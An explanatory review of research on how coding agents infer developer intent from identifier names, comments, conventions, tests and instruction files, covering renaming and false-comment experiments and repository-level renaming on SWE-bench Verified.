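# How coding agents infer developer intent from names, conventions and surrounding code

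## What a coding agent can read besides the request

A coding agent is a language model using software that lets it search a project, open and edit files, and run commands. Developers give it requests in ordinary language, which almost always leave some necessary decisions open. The *implicit intent* is what the developer wants but did not write in the request. The agent has to infer it from the project's names, comments, tests, the conventions of the surrounding code, and any written instructions. Some of these cues will be wrong or out of date, and some will contradict each other.

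The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its files, tools and standing instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two harnesses that appear often in the research.

### A task ID, number or string

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, give the example of a developer with a Python web API for managing tasks. The developer asks an agent to add the endpoint `GET /projects/<id>/tasks/<id>`, which looks up one task and returns it as JSON, a common text format for data. JSON has both numbers and strings, so the new code can send `"id": 7`, by writing `task.id`, or `"id": "7"`, by writing `str(task.id)`. Either one does what the developer asked. But a client program that compares IDs strictly will treat 7 and "7" as different values, so a wrong guess can break a program the agent never looked at.

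The database stores the ID as an integer, so returning it unchanged takes the least effort. All four agents that Zhu and colleagues tested did this when the repository had no other endpoints to copy.

An agent adding an endpoint can usually read the project's existing ones. A handler is the function that answers one kind of web request, and in the example the handler that lists tasks already returns the numeric `task.id`. That is a *precedent*, existing code that shows how the project made a choice before. It is also a *local* precedent, because it is in the part of the program that the agent is extending. The handlers for projects, a few files away, might return strings, but in the full experiment agents nearly always followed the task handlers. A precedent records a choice without the reason for it. The team may have discussed the ID format and settled on numbers, or the first developer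 may have just typed whatever was shorter.

Names and comments could point the other way. The example includes neither, but a real repository easily might. A helper function named `public_id_string` would give an agent some reason to think that IDs leave the API as strings, although the name alone does not establish that anyone still uses the function, or even that it returns a string. A comment above one handler might read "send IDs as strings, the browser client rounds large integers". This is a real problem, because JavaScript numbers cannot represent every integer above $2^{53}$ exactly. The comment gives a reason, which the precedent does not, but it could be three years old, and the team may have replaced the client since.

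Existing tests sometimes show which form the code expects. If a test for the task endpoints expects the integer 7, the agent has good evidence that some code depends on numbers. If the test converts both values to text before comparing them, the agent has no evidence either way. Zhu and colleagues score the agent's work with *hidden tests*, which the agent cannot see, and they deliberately wrote these tests to accept both forms. A pass shows that the endpoint works, and the researchers inspect the code separately to see which form the agent chose.

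Finally, there may be an *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the agent's context at the start of a session. Zhu and colleagues tried one with the rule "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint", followed by a statement that the rule takes priority over the existing handlers. Unlike everything else in the example, this rule was written for the agent and specifies which cue to follow when they conflict, though it can still go out of date, as a comment can.

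### Why names and habits carry information

An *identifier* is a name that a programmer gives to a variable, function, class, file or module. Changing an identifier everywhere it occurs, for example from `task` to `var0`, usually doesn't affect how the program behaves. It can do so if the program looks up a function by its name while running, or shares a name with outside software. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases when they use renaming to test language models. The field name `"id"` in the JSON above is a shared name because clients rely on it.

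*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as carrying two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer does. The natural-language channel, mainly names and comments, explains the code's purpose to other people, and the computer ignores it. Developers read both because stepping through code to work out what it does is slow. A reader, human or model, who sees a function named `quicksort` can skip the stepping if the name is correct. On this account, human readers are always guessing at the intended meaning from cues in the text, while the computer has only one interpretation. The two channels can also stop matching, which leaves the project with a misleading function name or an outdated comment.

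Small words in an identifier can change its meaning. Newman, Peruma and colleagues (2025), in *On the structure and semantics of identifier names*, collected 1,275 identifiers from 30 open-source systems to study words such as "all", "on" and "if". In `find_all_textures`, "all" rules out a subset. In `warn_if_error`, "if" makes the action conditional. An agent that misses "all" has misread what the function is for, even if it got the noun and the verb right. Newman and colleagues also cite an estimate that identifiers make up roughly 70% of the characters in code.

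None of this would help a statistical model if programmers chose names and structures at random. They don't. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, whatever the language would allow, and that a language model can therefore predict them. They tested this with n-gram models, which estimate the next token (a word or symbol) from the few tokens before it by counting how often each sequence occurs in a body of text. Their measure was cross-entropy, the model's average surprise per token:

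$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1 \ldots a_{i-1})$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. A lower value means the text is more predictable. For English text the value fell to just under 8 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among 256 equally likely words. For Java code it fell below 2 bits in some cases. The 2016 journal version of *On the Naturalness of Software* gives 3 to 4 bits as a more typical value, equivalent to a choice among 8 to 16 equally likely tokens. The researchers removed comments first, so the result applies to the code and its names.

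Because Java has a much stricter grammar than English, Hindle and colleagues checked whether the models had learned only the grammar. They trained a model on one Java project and tested it on nine others. For all ten projects, the model did worse on the others than on its own, which should not have happened if it had learned only the grammar they share. Each project also has its own vocabulary and recurring patterns. This finding bears most directly on coding agents, because it means the rest of a repository holds information about the next piece of code that general knowledge of the language does not supply.

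The repetition is also local. Adding a small cache of recently seen sequences to an n-gram model greatly improves its predictions, because a pattern that has just occurred in a file is likely to occur there again. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) add that the repetition is nested, with particular local names recurring inside their own scope, the region of the program where they are valid. Today's agents run on vastly larger models, so their behaviour can't be inferred directly from these older ones. Still, the statistics give an agent a decent reason to look at the neighbouring task handler before a distant one.

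A *convention* is a practice that a project's developers follow on purpose, or would at least defend if asked, though the language does not require it. An example is how the project reports errors. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) divides conventions into "laws", which a team states and enforces, and "mores", which develop without anyone writing them down. Teams care about both. Of 169 code reviews at Microsoft, 38% contained feedback about conventions and 24% about naming.

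Mores, a project's unwritten conventions, are the hard part because there is no document to consult. Allamanis and colleagues built a tool, Naturalize, that learns them from the code. Given a variable name, it collects other names that occur in similar surroundings in the project, substitutes each one, and scores the result with an n-gram model trained on the project's other files. It proposes a change only when an alternative beats the current name by a set margin, so it proposes nothing when the code shows no consensus. The researchers tested how often it could recover the names programmers had actually chosen. It was 94% accurate while making suggestions at half of the places where it could have made one. This is good evidence that a program can learn unwritten naming habits from examples alone, but the tool covered only names and formatting, not conventions such as how to handle errors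 or whether to use numeric or string IDs.

### What names do for human readers

Experiments with developers give some idea of how much good names help. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, asked 88 Java developers to find a semantic defect, where the code does the wrong thing. With longer, more descriptive names, the developers found it about 14% faster and changed reading direction less often. Peruma (2019), in *Towards a Model to Appraise and Suggest Identifier Names*, cites an estimate that developers spend 19% more time on comprehension when names are poor. But abbreviated names did as well as full words in experiments where 100 participants fixed faults in C and Java programs. Shen and colleagues also note that the effect of descriptive names varies with the task and the developer's experience.

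Misleading names pose a different problem from short ones. Programmers look for "beacons", recognisable bits of code that suggest what a program does. Shen and colleagues cite 1991 work by Susan Wiedenbeck in which misleading beacons led readers to a false first interpretation. An agent misled by a bad name is therefore making a mistake that people also make. The important thing in both cases is to revise the first guess after looking at the rest of the code.

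### How the cues reach the model

The model receives a project as text, by two routes. The harness begins the session with messages containing its own general instructions, the contents of the instruction file, and the developer's request. Code arrives later as tool output, when the model calls tools to search for a phrase or open a file and the harness adds the results to the context. When the model writes the new handler, all of this text forms one long sequence, with markers that separate messages from tool output. (Developers of models generally intend messages to outrank tool output, which matters when a written rule and the existing code conflict.) A rule in a loaded instruction file is in the context from the start, while the comment about the browser client can have no influence unless the agent opens that file or a search returns the line. An agent may ignore a cue because it gave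 the cue little weight or because it never read it, and the finished code looks the same in both cases.

### Understanding a cue, following it, and being right to

When an agent gets something wrong, it is easy to confuse whether it understood the cue, whether it acted on it, and whether it should have acted on it.

An agent can notice a convention without following it, or follow one without understanding it. Zhu and colleagues ran 45 trials of the ID example with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which the task handlers returned numbers and one to three of the project handlers returned strings. The project files appeared in the agent's context every time. The agent discussed the conflicting ID formats in 22 of the transcripts, but it followed the task handlers in all 45 trials. Someone who saw only the finished code might wrongly conclude that the agent had missed the string IDs in at least those 22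 trials. The other 23 transcripts are harder to interpret, because an agent can take account of something without mentioning it. An agent can also copy `str(task.id)` from a neighbouring file without knowing why the ID is converted to a string.

Whether an agent should follow a cue depends on what the developer wants, which even an accurate reading of the code may not reveal. A similar problem arose when Allamanis and colleagues sent suggestions from the tool Naturalize to the developers of JUnit, a testing framework for Java. The developers refused to rename a variable from `e` to `t` because "we should consistently use e". When the researchers pointed to places in JUnit's own code that supported `t`, the developers treated the pattern as a mistake and changed those places to match their rule.

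The task API could be in the same position. If the team has decided to move to string IDs but has not converted the old handlers, every numeric handler in the repository sets the wrong precedent. Unless someone wrote that decision down where the agent will read it, the agent can only find out by asking.

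## Experiments on short programs with altered names and comments

In ordinary code a function's name usually matches its behaviour, so a model that describes the function correctly could have relied on either. Researchers separate the two with a *semantics-preserving renaming*, which changes only the names and leaves the program's behaviour the same. They give a model the same program under several sets of names, ask the same question each time, and compare the scores.

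Some replacement names are similar to the originals, such as `total` for `sum`, and keep most of the meaning. A *neutral name*, such as `var0`, carries no information about what the code does. A *misleading name* is a meaningful word that suggests something the code doesn't do. If a model's score falls when neutral names replace the originals, the model was using the original names. If misleading names lower the score further, they do harm beyond the loss of the original names.

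Most programs in these experiments are single functions or classes, and the model usually has to answer without running the code or opening other files. This makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out a lot of what a coding agent does.

### Face/Off

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues published Face/Off, a framework that is one of the more thorough tests of this kind. Its large models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, date from 2023 and 2024. They are far behind the models in today's coding agents, so the differences between naming conditions matter more than the scores.

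For most of the tasks, the researchers took 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions paired with written descriptions. They made three versions of each, with similar, neutral and misleading names. For the misleading version, they took names from another function chosen at random, replacing function names with function names and parameters with parameters in order of appearance. They checked that nothing else in the parsed program had changed. Because the choice was random, a borrowed name will occasionally fit. The researchers did not change the names of outside functions that the code calls, so even the neutral version keeps some informative words.

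They used four tasks:

| Task | Model and measure | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a description matches the code | GPT-4o-mini, % correct | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Find the code for a description | Text-embedding-3, mean reciprocal rank | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summarise the code in a sentence | GPT-4o-mini, ROUGE-L | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
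| Complete a half-written function | GPT-4o-mini, Pass@1 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

In the matching task, half of the descriptions are correct, so guessing would score 50%. Nearly all of the extra errors GPT-4o-mini made with altered names were rejections of correct descriptions. It accepted 76.5% of the correct descriptions with the original names, 59.5% with neutral names and 39.2% with misleading ones. It rejected at least 96% of the wrong descriptions in every condition.

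In the search task, a model turns code and text into numerical representations and ranks functions by their similarity to a query. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the right function's position in the ranking. It is multiplied by 100 here, so a model that always placed the right function second would score 50. ROUGE-L measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps, in order, with the original description. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt.

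In the completion task, the model received the function's opening line and the start of its body, without a description of the problem, and had to write the rest. Contrary to the earlier pattern, all four large models did better with neutral names than with similar ones, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with neutral names (89.4%) than with the originals (86.2%). Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym may bring in stray associations that a placeholder doesn't, though they didn't test this. Every model still did worst with misleading names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell to 57.5%.

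When the researchers changed one identifier at a time, summary quality fell most when they changed the function's name, even though that name appeared about once per snippet and a parameter appeared about three times. This makes sense because a function's name usually describes its purpose more directly than anything else in the code.

### Losing a cue and being misled by one

The model might score lower on code with misleading names just because the code looks odd. Shen and colleagues therefore tested whether its answers shift towards the meaning of the borrowed names. They showed the model a function with two descriptions, one of that function and one of the function the names came from, and asked it to choose between them.

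GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with either the original or neutral names, but 76.11% of the time with the donor's names. Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also lost almost no accuracy with neutral names, but lost 20 to 25 percentage points with misleading ones. GPT-3.5-turbo fell to 52%, about the same as random guessing.

This also helps explain why neutral names lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than eight points in the matching test but not at all here. This is probably because matching requires judging whether a description fits well enough, and the model became less likely to accept a description without names. It could still use the code alone to tell which of two descriptions was right for nearly every function. But when the function had a donor's names, it followed them instead of the code in almost a quarter of cases.

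The summaries shifted in the same direction, but less. With misleading names, they were more similar to the donor's description than to a random one, but they were still most similar to the correct description.

Shen and colleagues also give one code-completion example. The original function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference, even though the preceding line computed a mean.

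The researchers then collected 317 variables whose types follow from nearby code and asked for each variable's type. A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a number, a string or a list. After the line `x = []`, for example, `x` holds a list whatever its name is. Before asking, the researchers replaced each variable's name with either a placeholder or a real name typical of a different type.

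Here the naming effect nearly disappeared. GPT-4o-mini answered correctly 82.6% of the time with the original name, 79.5% with a placeholder and 84.9% with a misleading name. Across three models, no difference from the results with the original names was statistically significant. Models seem to rely on names less when they can read the answer in the code.

This control is weaker than it looks because it changed only one variable's name at a time, while in the main tasks the researchers replaced all the eligible names at once. Most of the variables also held simple types, which the models nearly always got right. Part of the difference may therefore come from the milder change and the easier question.

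### Newer models

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested GPT-4o and three models from 2025: Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models summarized programs from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes with long, descriptive names, while LiveCodeBench contains programming contest solutions in which half of the variable names have two characters or fewer. GPT-4o graded the summaries, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

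Removing the names from the ClassEval programs lowered the scores for whole-class summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 for GPT-4o and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3. On the contest programs, the largest drop was under six points, and Llama 4 Maverick's score rose slightly. In one ClassEval example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper implementation when the names were present. Without them, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game. A contest function that turns a string into a palindrome got essentially the same summary with or without names, because its few lines make the purpose clear.

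Le and colleagues also gave the models a program and an input and asked for the output. Names don't affect the correct answer, but scores still tended to fall when the names were changed. The order of the drops differed from what Face/Off would suggest. On the contest programs, look-alike names, which are long strings that are hard to tell apart, lowered scores the most. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 80.2% with the original names to 56.4% with look-alikes and 75.5% with misleading names. Qwen3-Coder fell from 99.3% to 88.4% with look-alikes and 93.8% with misleading names. On the 37 ClassEval programs, no one kind of name was worst for every model.

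Look-alike names probably lower the score because they make variables harder to tell apart, as they would for a person. They don't suggest a wrong meaning, so a fall in the score after renaming can come from mixing up variables rather than from what the names mean. Misleading words did fairly little harm to these larger models when the task was to follow the program step by step.

Small models did worse. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) ran a similar test on models of up to 8 billion parameters and compared them with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier experiment. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, predicted 63.8% of outputs correctly with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading names. Uninformative names also did little harm to SmolLM3-3B, but its accuracy was about ten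 points lower with misleading names than with uninformative ones.

The students overall scored about 38% with either kind of replacement. The most experienced of them seemed to improve, from 40% with the original names to 44% with uninformative names and 56% with misleading ones. None of the stronger models showed this pattern. The researchers think experienced programmers rely less on names and more on structure. That may be right, but judging from the percentages, the 56% comes from only about 27 answers, and reading structure well doesn't by itself explain why these students would score higher with misleading names than with the originals.

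### Putting names back

In the experiments so far, a model reads a program with altered names and answers a question about it. A coding agent also writes names, and it can choose a wrong one even when it interprets the code correctly.

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on obfuscated JavaScript. Obfuscators scramble a program's structure and hide its words in an encoded table, and deobfuscation turns the result back into readable code. Before running the obfuscator, he gave some parts of the program wrong names. In a physics simulation, he named the force that pushes points apart `attraction` and the damping that slows them down `amplification`.

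In exploratory runs on the readable version, Opus 4.6 caught and corrected wrong names by working through the arithmetic. When it reconstructed the scrambled version, it used the wrong name `attraction` in all eight baseline runs. It also kept wrong names in all five runs on a second program, which finds the shortest path across a map. In 15 of the 17 physics runs that Guzmán Lorenzo checked by hand, the model used a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or explanation, so it had evidently identified the force as a repulsion.

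Warnings made no difference. The wrong names remained in all 12 runs, whether the model was given the plain request, asked to verify the names, asked to check each one against the mathematics, or told that the table of words might be adversarial. Asking for "a fresh implementation" from scratch did help. `attraction` then appeared in one run out of five and `amplification` in none, and the path-finding program had correct names every time. Asking the model to rewrite the code with correct names helped less, and often produced both the right and the wrong name.

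Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model treats deobfuscation as a kind of translation, in which the words in the table are the source text. If so, keeping them is defensible, because someone who asks for the original program back may want the original names, including the bad ones. Names with no connection to the subject, such as `combustion` for the repulsive force, survived as often as plausible ones, which fits this explanation. But when he replaced the whole set with engineering terms, the model corrected them all. He thinks it may have recognised that the vocabulary belonged to another field.

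The study's only author used two programs of roughly a hundred lines each and small groups of runs, and he knew which names were wrong when he scored the comments. Still, the study shows that a wrong name in a model's output isn't proof that the model misread the code, and that the wording of a task can matter more than a warning to be careful.

A related question is how much of a name a model can rebuild from the rest of the code. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, took 51 recent Java projects, replaced the names of classes, methods and fields with meaningless ones, and asked three models to find and restore them. One was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in July 2026. (A field is a variable that belongs to an object or class.)

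The models were good at spotting meaningless names. The best setup scored 91.56% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms. The models were much worse at restoring the original names. Even when the researchers told them which names to replace, they recovered at most 16.42% exactly overall and 32.93% for fields. The model reached 16.42% when it could also see the whole class and the methods directly connected to the one it was working on. More code didn't always help, and longer methods were harder.

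Exact recovery is a strict standard. In one example, a model wrote `logger` where the developer had written `log`, which counts as a failure even though the difference hardly matters. Queyrut and colleagues therefore also measured similarity in spelling and meaning. Still, the low figure fits the Minesweeper example. Code limits the sensible names for something but usually leaves several, so the developer's choice adds information that a reader can't fully reconstruct.

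### False comments and useful ones

Comments can mislead a model too. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added false comments to short Python programs and asked 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 to predict the output. Some comments were general, such as a note that a variable does not affect the result. Others gave a specific false value, such as "The return value is 3" beside a line that returns 2.

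When the models had to answer immediately, the general comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average, and the specific hints by 11.1. Replacing names with placeholders lowered it by 4.6 points. The hints reduced accuracy most on the harder programs, which came from LiveCodeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on those fell by 32 points.

Letting the models work through the program step by step greatly reduced the effect of the hints, which then lowered scores by 4.6 points on average. It helped less with the general comments, which still lowered scores by 11 points. In one set of written steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traced a loop correctly and found that the answer variable had reached 4, but then gave the final value as 3, the number in the false comment. In another, GPT-4o worked out the contents of a dictionary correctly but then answered that it was empty, which matched a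 comment it had never mentioned.

In both cases the model correctly worked out what the code returns, but then gave the answer the comment implied. This isn't a reasonable use of evidence, because the question was what the code returns.

Lam and colleagues also told three of the models to ignore the comments. This had almost no effect when the models had to answer immediately. When DeepSeek-V3 worked step by step, the instruction raised its accuracy on programs with false general comments from 70% to 82%, compared with 92% on the same programs without those comments.

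Models trained to reason at length before answering were mostly more robust. On the harder programs, false hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by less than one point, although it wrote nearly three times as much reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini was the exception, losing 20 points at its low reasoning effort setting and 28 at its high one. QwQ-32B lost only about a point, but in four of 479 tasks it kept returning to the contradiction between the code and the hint, and in the worst case it repeated "Hmm" thousands of times.

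Newer models may handle such comments better. In his exploratory runs, Guzmán Lorenzo put wrong comments into readable code and found no effect on Claude Opus 4.6's analysis. These were single runs on one program, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would be fooled.

Models should not ignore comments, because a comment can clarify what the developer intended when the code alone does not. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, give the example of a function whose only line is `return sorted(list)`. In Python this puts capital letters before lower-case ones, which is correct if the developer wanted that order but a bug if the developer wanted to ignore case. A comment can specify which order was intended.

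To measure how much comments help models fix bugs, Vitale and colleagues collected about 116,000 pairs of faulty and repaired Java methods. Only about a fifth had comments from developers, and many of those were poor, so the researchers removed the existing comments and had GPT-3.5 write five sentences for each method, covering what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what should be true before or after it runs. GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the *repaired* version, and the researchers attached them to the faulty one. They trained two small models to produce the repair and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the developer's fix exactly.

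CodeT5+, trained on code with comments, fixed 2.8% of the test methods when the comments were absent and 9.8% when they were present. A small DeepSeek-Coder model improved from 5.1% without comments to 12.8% with them, and GPT-4.1, without special training, improved from 6.1% to 8.6%. The figures are low partly because many valid repairs don't match the developer's word for word.

GPT-3.5 had seen the repaired code when it wrote these comments, so they are better than any an agent could count on. A sentence about how the method works may nearly describe the missing line. The researchers partly checked this by retraining CodeT5+ without those sentences, and it still fixed 91% more methods than the version that never saw comments. But the remaining sentences also came from the repaired code, so the figures are best read as measuring how much an accurate, well-informed comment helps.

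Comments written from the faulty code gave no benefit. CodeT5+ did slightly worse with them than with none, falling from 3.3% to 2.9% in the version trained without comments. This is as one would expect, because a comment derived from faulty code describes the fault as if it were intended and gives no further information about what the developer wanted. The same problem could arise if an agent documents a function before anyone has checked it and a later agent takes the comment as a record of intent.

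### Whether a lower score means the model doesn't understand code

Renaming doesn't change a program's behaviour, but Shen and colleagues don't conclude that a model that understood the program would be unaffected. They write that their results don't mean identifiers are unhelpful, and that neither people nor models should ignore names.

The reasoning works only when the code determines the answer. Code determines what a program returns for a given input and the type of `x` after `x = []`, but often not what a function is for. A class that updates a grid and counts neighbours might be Minesweeper or part of an image filter, and its name is good evidence about which. A model that gives a vaguer summary without the name may be accurately describing the evidence that remains. The completion task has the same difficulty. A function that begins by computing a mean could go on to compute many things,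 and without a problem description, its name is the best clue to which one the developer wanted.

The scoring method can also mislead. Shen and colleagues shuffled every word and symbol in the CodeSearchNet functions into random order, which destroys the program. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of the scrambled text scored 15.0 on ROUGE-L, the same as its summaries of intact programs with neutral names. Evidently a summary can earn much of its score by mentioning the right topic, so the score is a poor test of whether the model followed the program, and a drop in the score is weak evidence that it didn't.

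Some of the points a model loses when names change may never have reflected understanding. *When Names Disappear* paired familiar benchmark programs with new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones. On the contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the published output nine times with the original names, five times with look-alike names and three times with misleading names. The names seem to help the model recall an answer it has seen before. Removing them then lowers the score on the published inputs by taking away a shortcut, and the lower score measures understanding more accurately.

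The errors in choosing between two descriptions in Face/Off are harder to excuse, because GPT-4o-mini could get the answer from the code. It was almost always right when the code had neutral names, but wrong nearly a quarter of the time when the same code had the donor's names. The model gave the names too much weight against evidence it could use. CodeCrash shows this more directly, in cases where the model's own working contains the correct result.

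If models give names too much weight, a warning might help. Shen and colleagues told models that names might have been changed and had them replace every name with a placeholder before summarising the code. They also showed the models worked examples with altered names. This recovered some of the loss from misleading names, but no model regained its original score. They also retrained three small models on code with neutral names. CodeT5's score on code with misleading names rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score on ordinary code fell from 22.6 to 20.9. A model trained to rely less on names loses some of the benefit of good ones, and most names in working projects are presumably closer to good names than to ones borrowed at random.

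Whether a model should follow a function's name or its body can depend on the task. Suppose a function called `sort_ascending` sorts its list in descending order. A model asked what the function returns should go by the body. If it is asked to repair the function, it should probably go by the name, since the developer is more likely to have made a mistake in the code than to have chosen a name for the opposite operation. Face/Off can count every answer that follows the name as an error because the researchers put the wrong names there themselves. An agent that finds the same mismatch in a repository doesn't know whether the name or the code is wrong, and has to look for evidence in callers, tests or documentation.

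## Experiments that rename whole repositories

A model that sees a single function can check the function's name only against its body. A coding agent can also open the files that call the function, search for other uses of the name, and run the code. Renaming could therefore harm an agent much less than it harmed the models in the snippet experiments. But an agent also relies on names to decide where to look. If a bug report mentions `QuerySet`, searching for that word is the quickest way to find the right file, and in a large project the agent will never read most of the others.

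When a repository keeps its original names, agents often go almost straight to the right place. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) counted the files that agents opened on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from popular Python projects. The agent gets the repository and the issue text, and hidden tests check its repair. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%.

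### Translating every name

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested what happens on the same benchmark when a project no longer looks familiar. Their framework, SchrodingerRepo, can change a task at four levels:

1. It rewrites the issue in different words.
2. It replaces the names of the project's files, modules, classes and functions.
3. It reorders the definitions inside files.
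4. It rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

A program splits the project's identifiers into words and gives each word a substitute. For example, if "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", the agent sees the `QuerySet` class in the web framework Django as `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in every other name that contains it. The files on disk keep the original names. The program puts the new names into the output when the agent opens a file or runs a test, and changes them back in the agent's commands before they run. It also translates the issue, so a class mentioned there still matches the class in the code. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.

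The researchers used mini-swe-agent, a simple harness in which the model does everything through shell commands, and allowed up to 250 actions per task. They tried three sets of changes for each task and averaged the results. These are the scores for renaming alone:

| Model | Pass@1, original names | Pass@1, new names | Actions per task, original names | Actions per task, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
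| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 20.5 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 98.1 |

Renaming lowered Pass@1 by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points and raised the number of actions by 33% to 112%. No other change had as large an effect on its own. Rewording the issue made no difference to two of the models and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score by two points, while reordering or rewriting code lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points. The comparison is slightly biased toward renaming, because the renaming covered the whole project while the reordering and rewriting covered only code related to the official fix.

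When all four changes were applied together, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration: moving around the project, searching, reading, and running small pieces of code to see what they did. The rest were editing and testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly searched and read, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash ran a lot more code. DeepSeek also kept the largest share of its original score, which Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute to its greater tendency to explore. That may be right, but DeepSeek was also the strongest of the three models before the changes.

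In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in how Django generates a method called `get_FOO_display()` for some fields, where FOO is the field's name. The generated method overwrote one with the same name that the developer had written. In the original, unrenamed code, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in Django's models folder and found the line that installs the method. It then added a check for an existing method, and the whole run took 37 actions.

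With all four changes, the models folder became `storage_engine/object_models` and the generated method became `render_FOO_label()`. The agent listed directories, went through the Python files, and searched source and tests before it found the right place. It then read the surrounding code, tests and configuration files and set up a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

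That run succeeded, but it came within 33 actions of the limit. Some of the points may therefore have been lost because agents ran out of actions. A higher limit might recover them, but it would take more time and money.

### Meaning or memory

Renaming the identifiers throughout a famous project removes two kinds of help. The name `QuerySet` roughly describes what the class does, and it also lets a model trained on public code recognise Django, whose layout and past bugs the model may remember. A developer with a private codebase benefits only from the description, so applying these results to private code requires knowing how much of the drop in performance comes from losing each kind of help.

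In a preliminary test, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the models remembered many of the tasks. The models had no access to the repository and saw only a task's ID and a few pieces of the issue, with more pieces added each round. Human experts judged whether the answers contained task-specific details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and could reproduce parts of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%.

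*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a name can trigger this kind of memory. Pydantic is a Python library for checking data, and its second version changed many names and rules. The researchers asked models to move two web applications from version 1 to version 2 without opening any files or using any tools, so the models had only the task description and their memory. In 32 of 36 trials, the result passed the same 53 of 79 tests.

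The researchers then kept the library's behaviour but changed its names, so that `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`. After this change, 66 of 70 trials, across seven model families, ended at the same score, passing the same 24 tests. Those tests covered ordinary parts of a web application, which a model can write without knowing the library. The failed tests depended on the renamed rules.

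This is good evidence that familiar names give access to memorised facts, and that models from different companies have memorised largely the same ones. It doesn't measure how much renaming hurts an agent's performance, because an agent could have opened the files. Mohammadi and colleagues used four invented libraries to show how much reading the files could help. Working from memory, no model completed a migration in 154 trials. When the prompt contained the rules and the source code, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran a few renamed Pydantic trials with tools, in a repository padded with irrelevant code. With the renaming, Claude Code went from one success in six runs to none in three, and Codex CLI went from two in six to two in three. These are far too few runs to show an effect either way.

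Models can also keep using old names after symbols are renamed. In 52 further trials, Mohammadi and colleagues renamed 5, 10 or all 19 symbols in a set and checked which names appeared in the result. The models used only the new name for 30% of the renamed symbols when five were renamed, and for 18% when 10 or 19 were. They used both the old and new names for 8% of the renamed symbols when five were renamed, and for 39% when all 19 were. A team that has renamed half of a well-known library's interface could have the same problem.

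Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether memory explained the losses on SWE-bench Verified by using 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the original code and the same number with all four changes. The changes increased the number of actions it took by 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers conclude that the changes mainly take away familiarity and don't make a task harder in itself.

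The unchanged score is weak support for that. On SWE-bench Verified, the four changes together had cut GPT-5.4-mini's score by about a quarter. The same proportional drop here would have been only four or five tasks, so chance variation could have masked it, and this was the only model tested. The model also failed most of these tasks even with the original names, so it had few successes to lose. The small rise in actions is stronger evidence, although an agent that is going to fail anyway may not explore in the same way. The model couldn't have memorised these fixes, but new tasks can come from old projects, so it might already have learned the projects' files and names.

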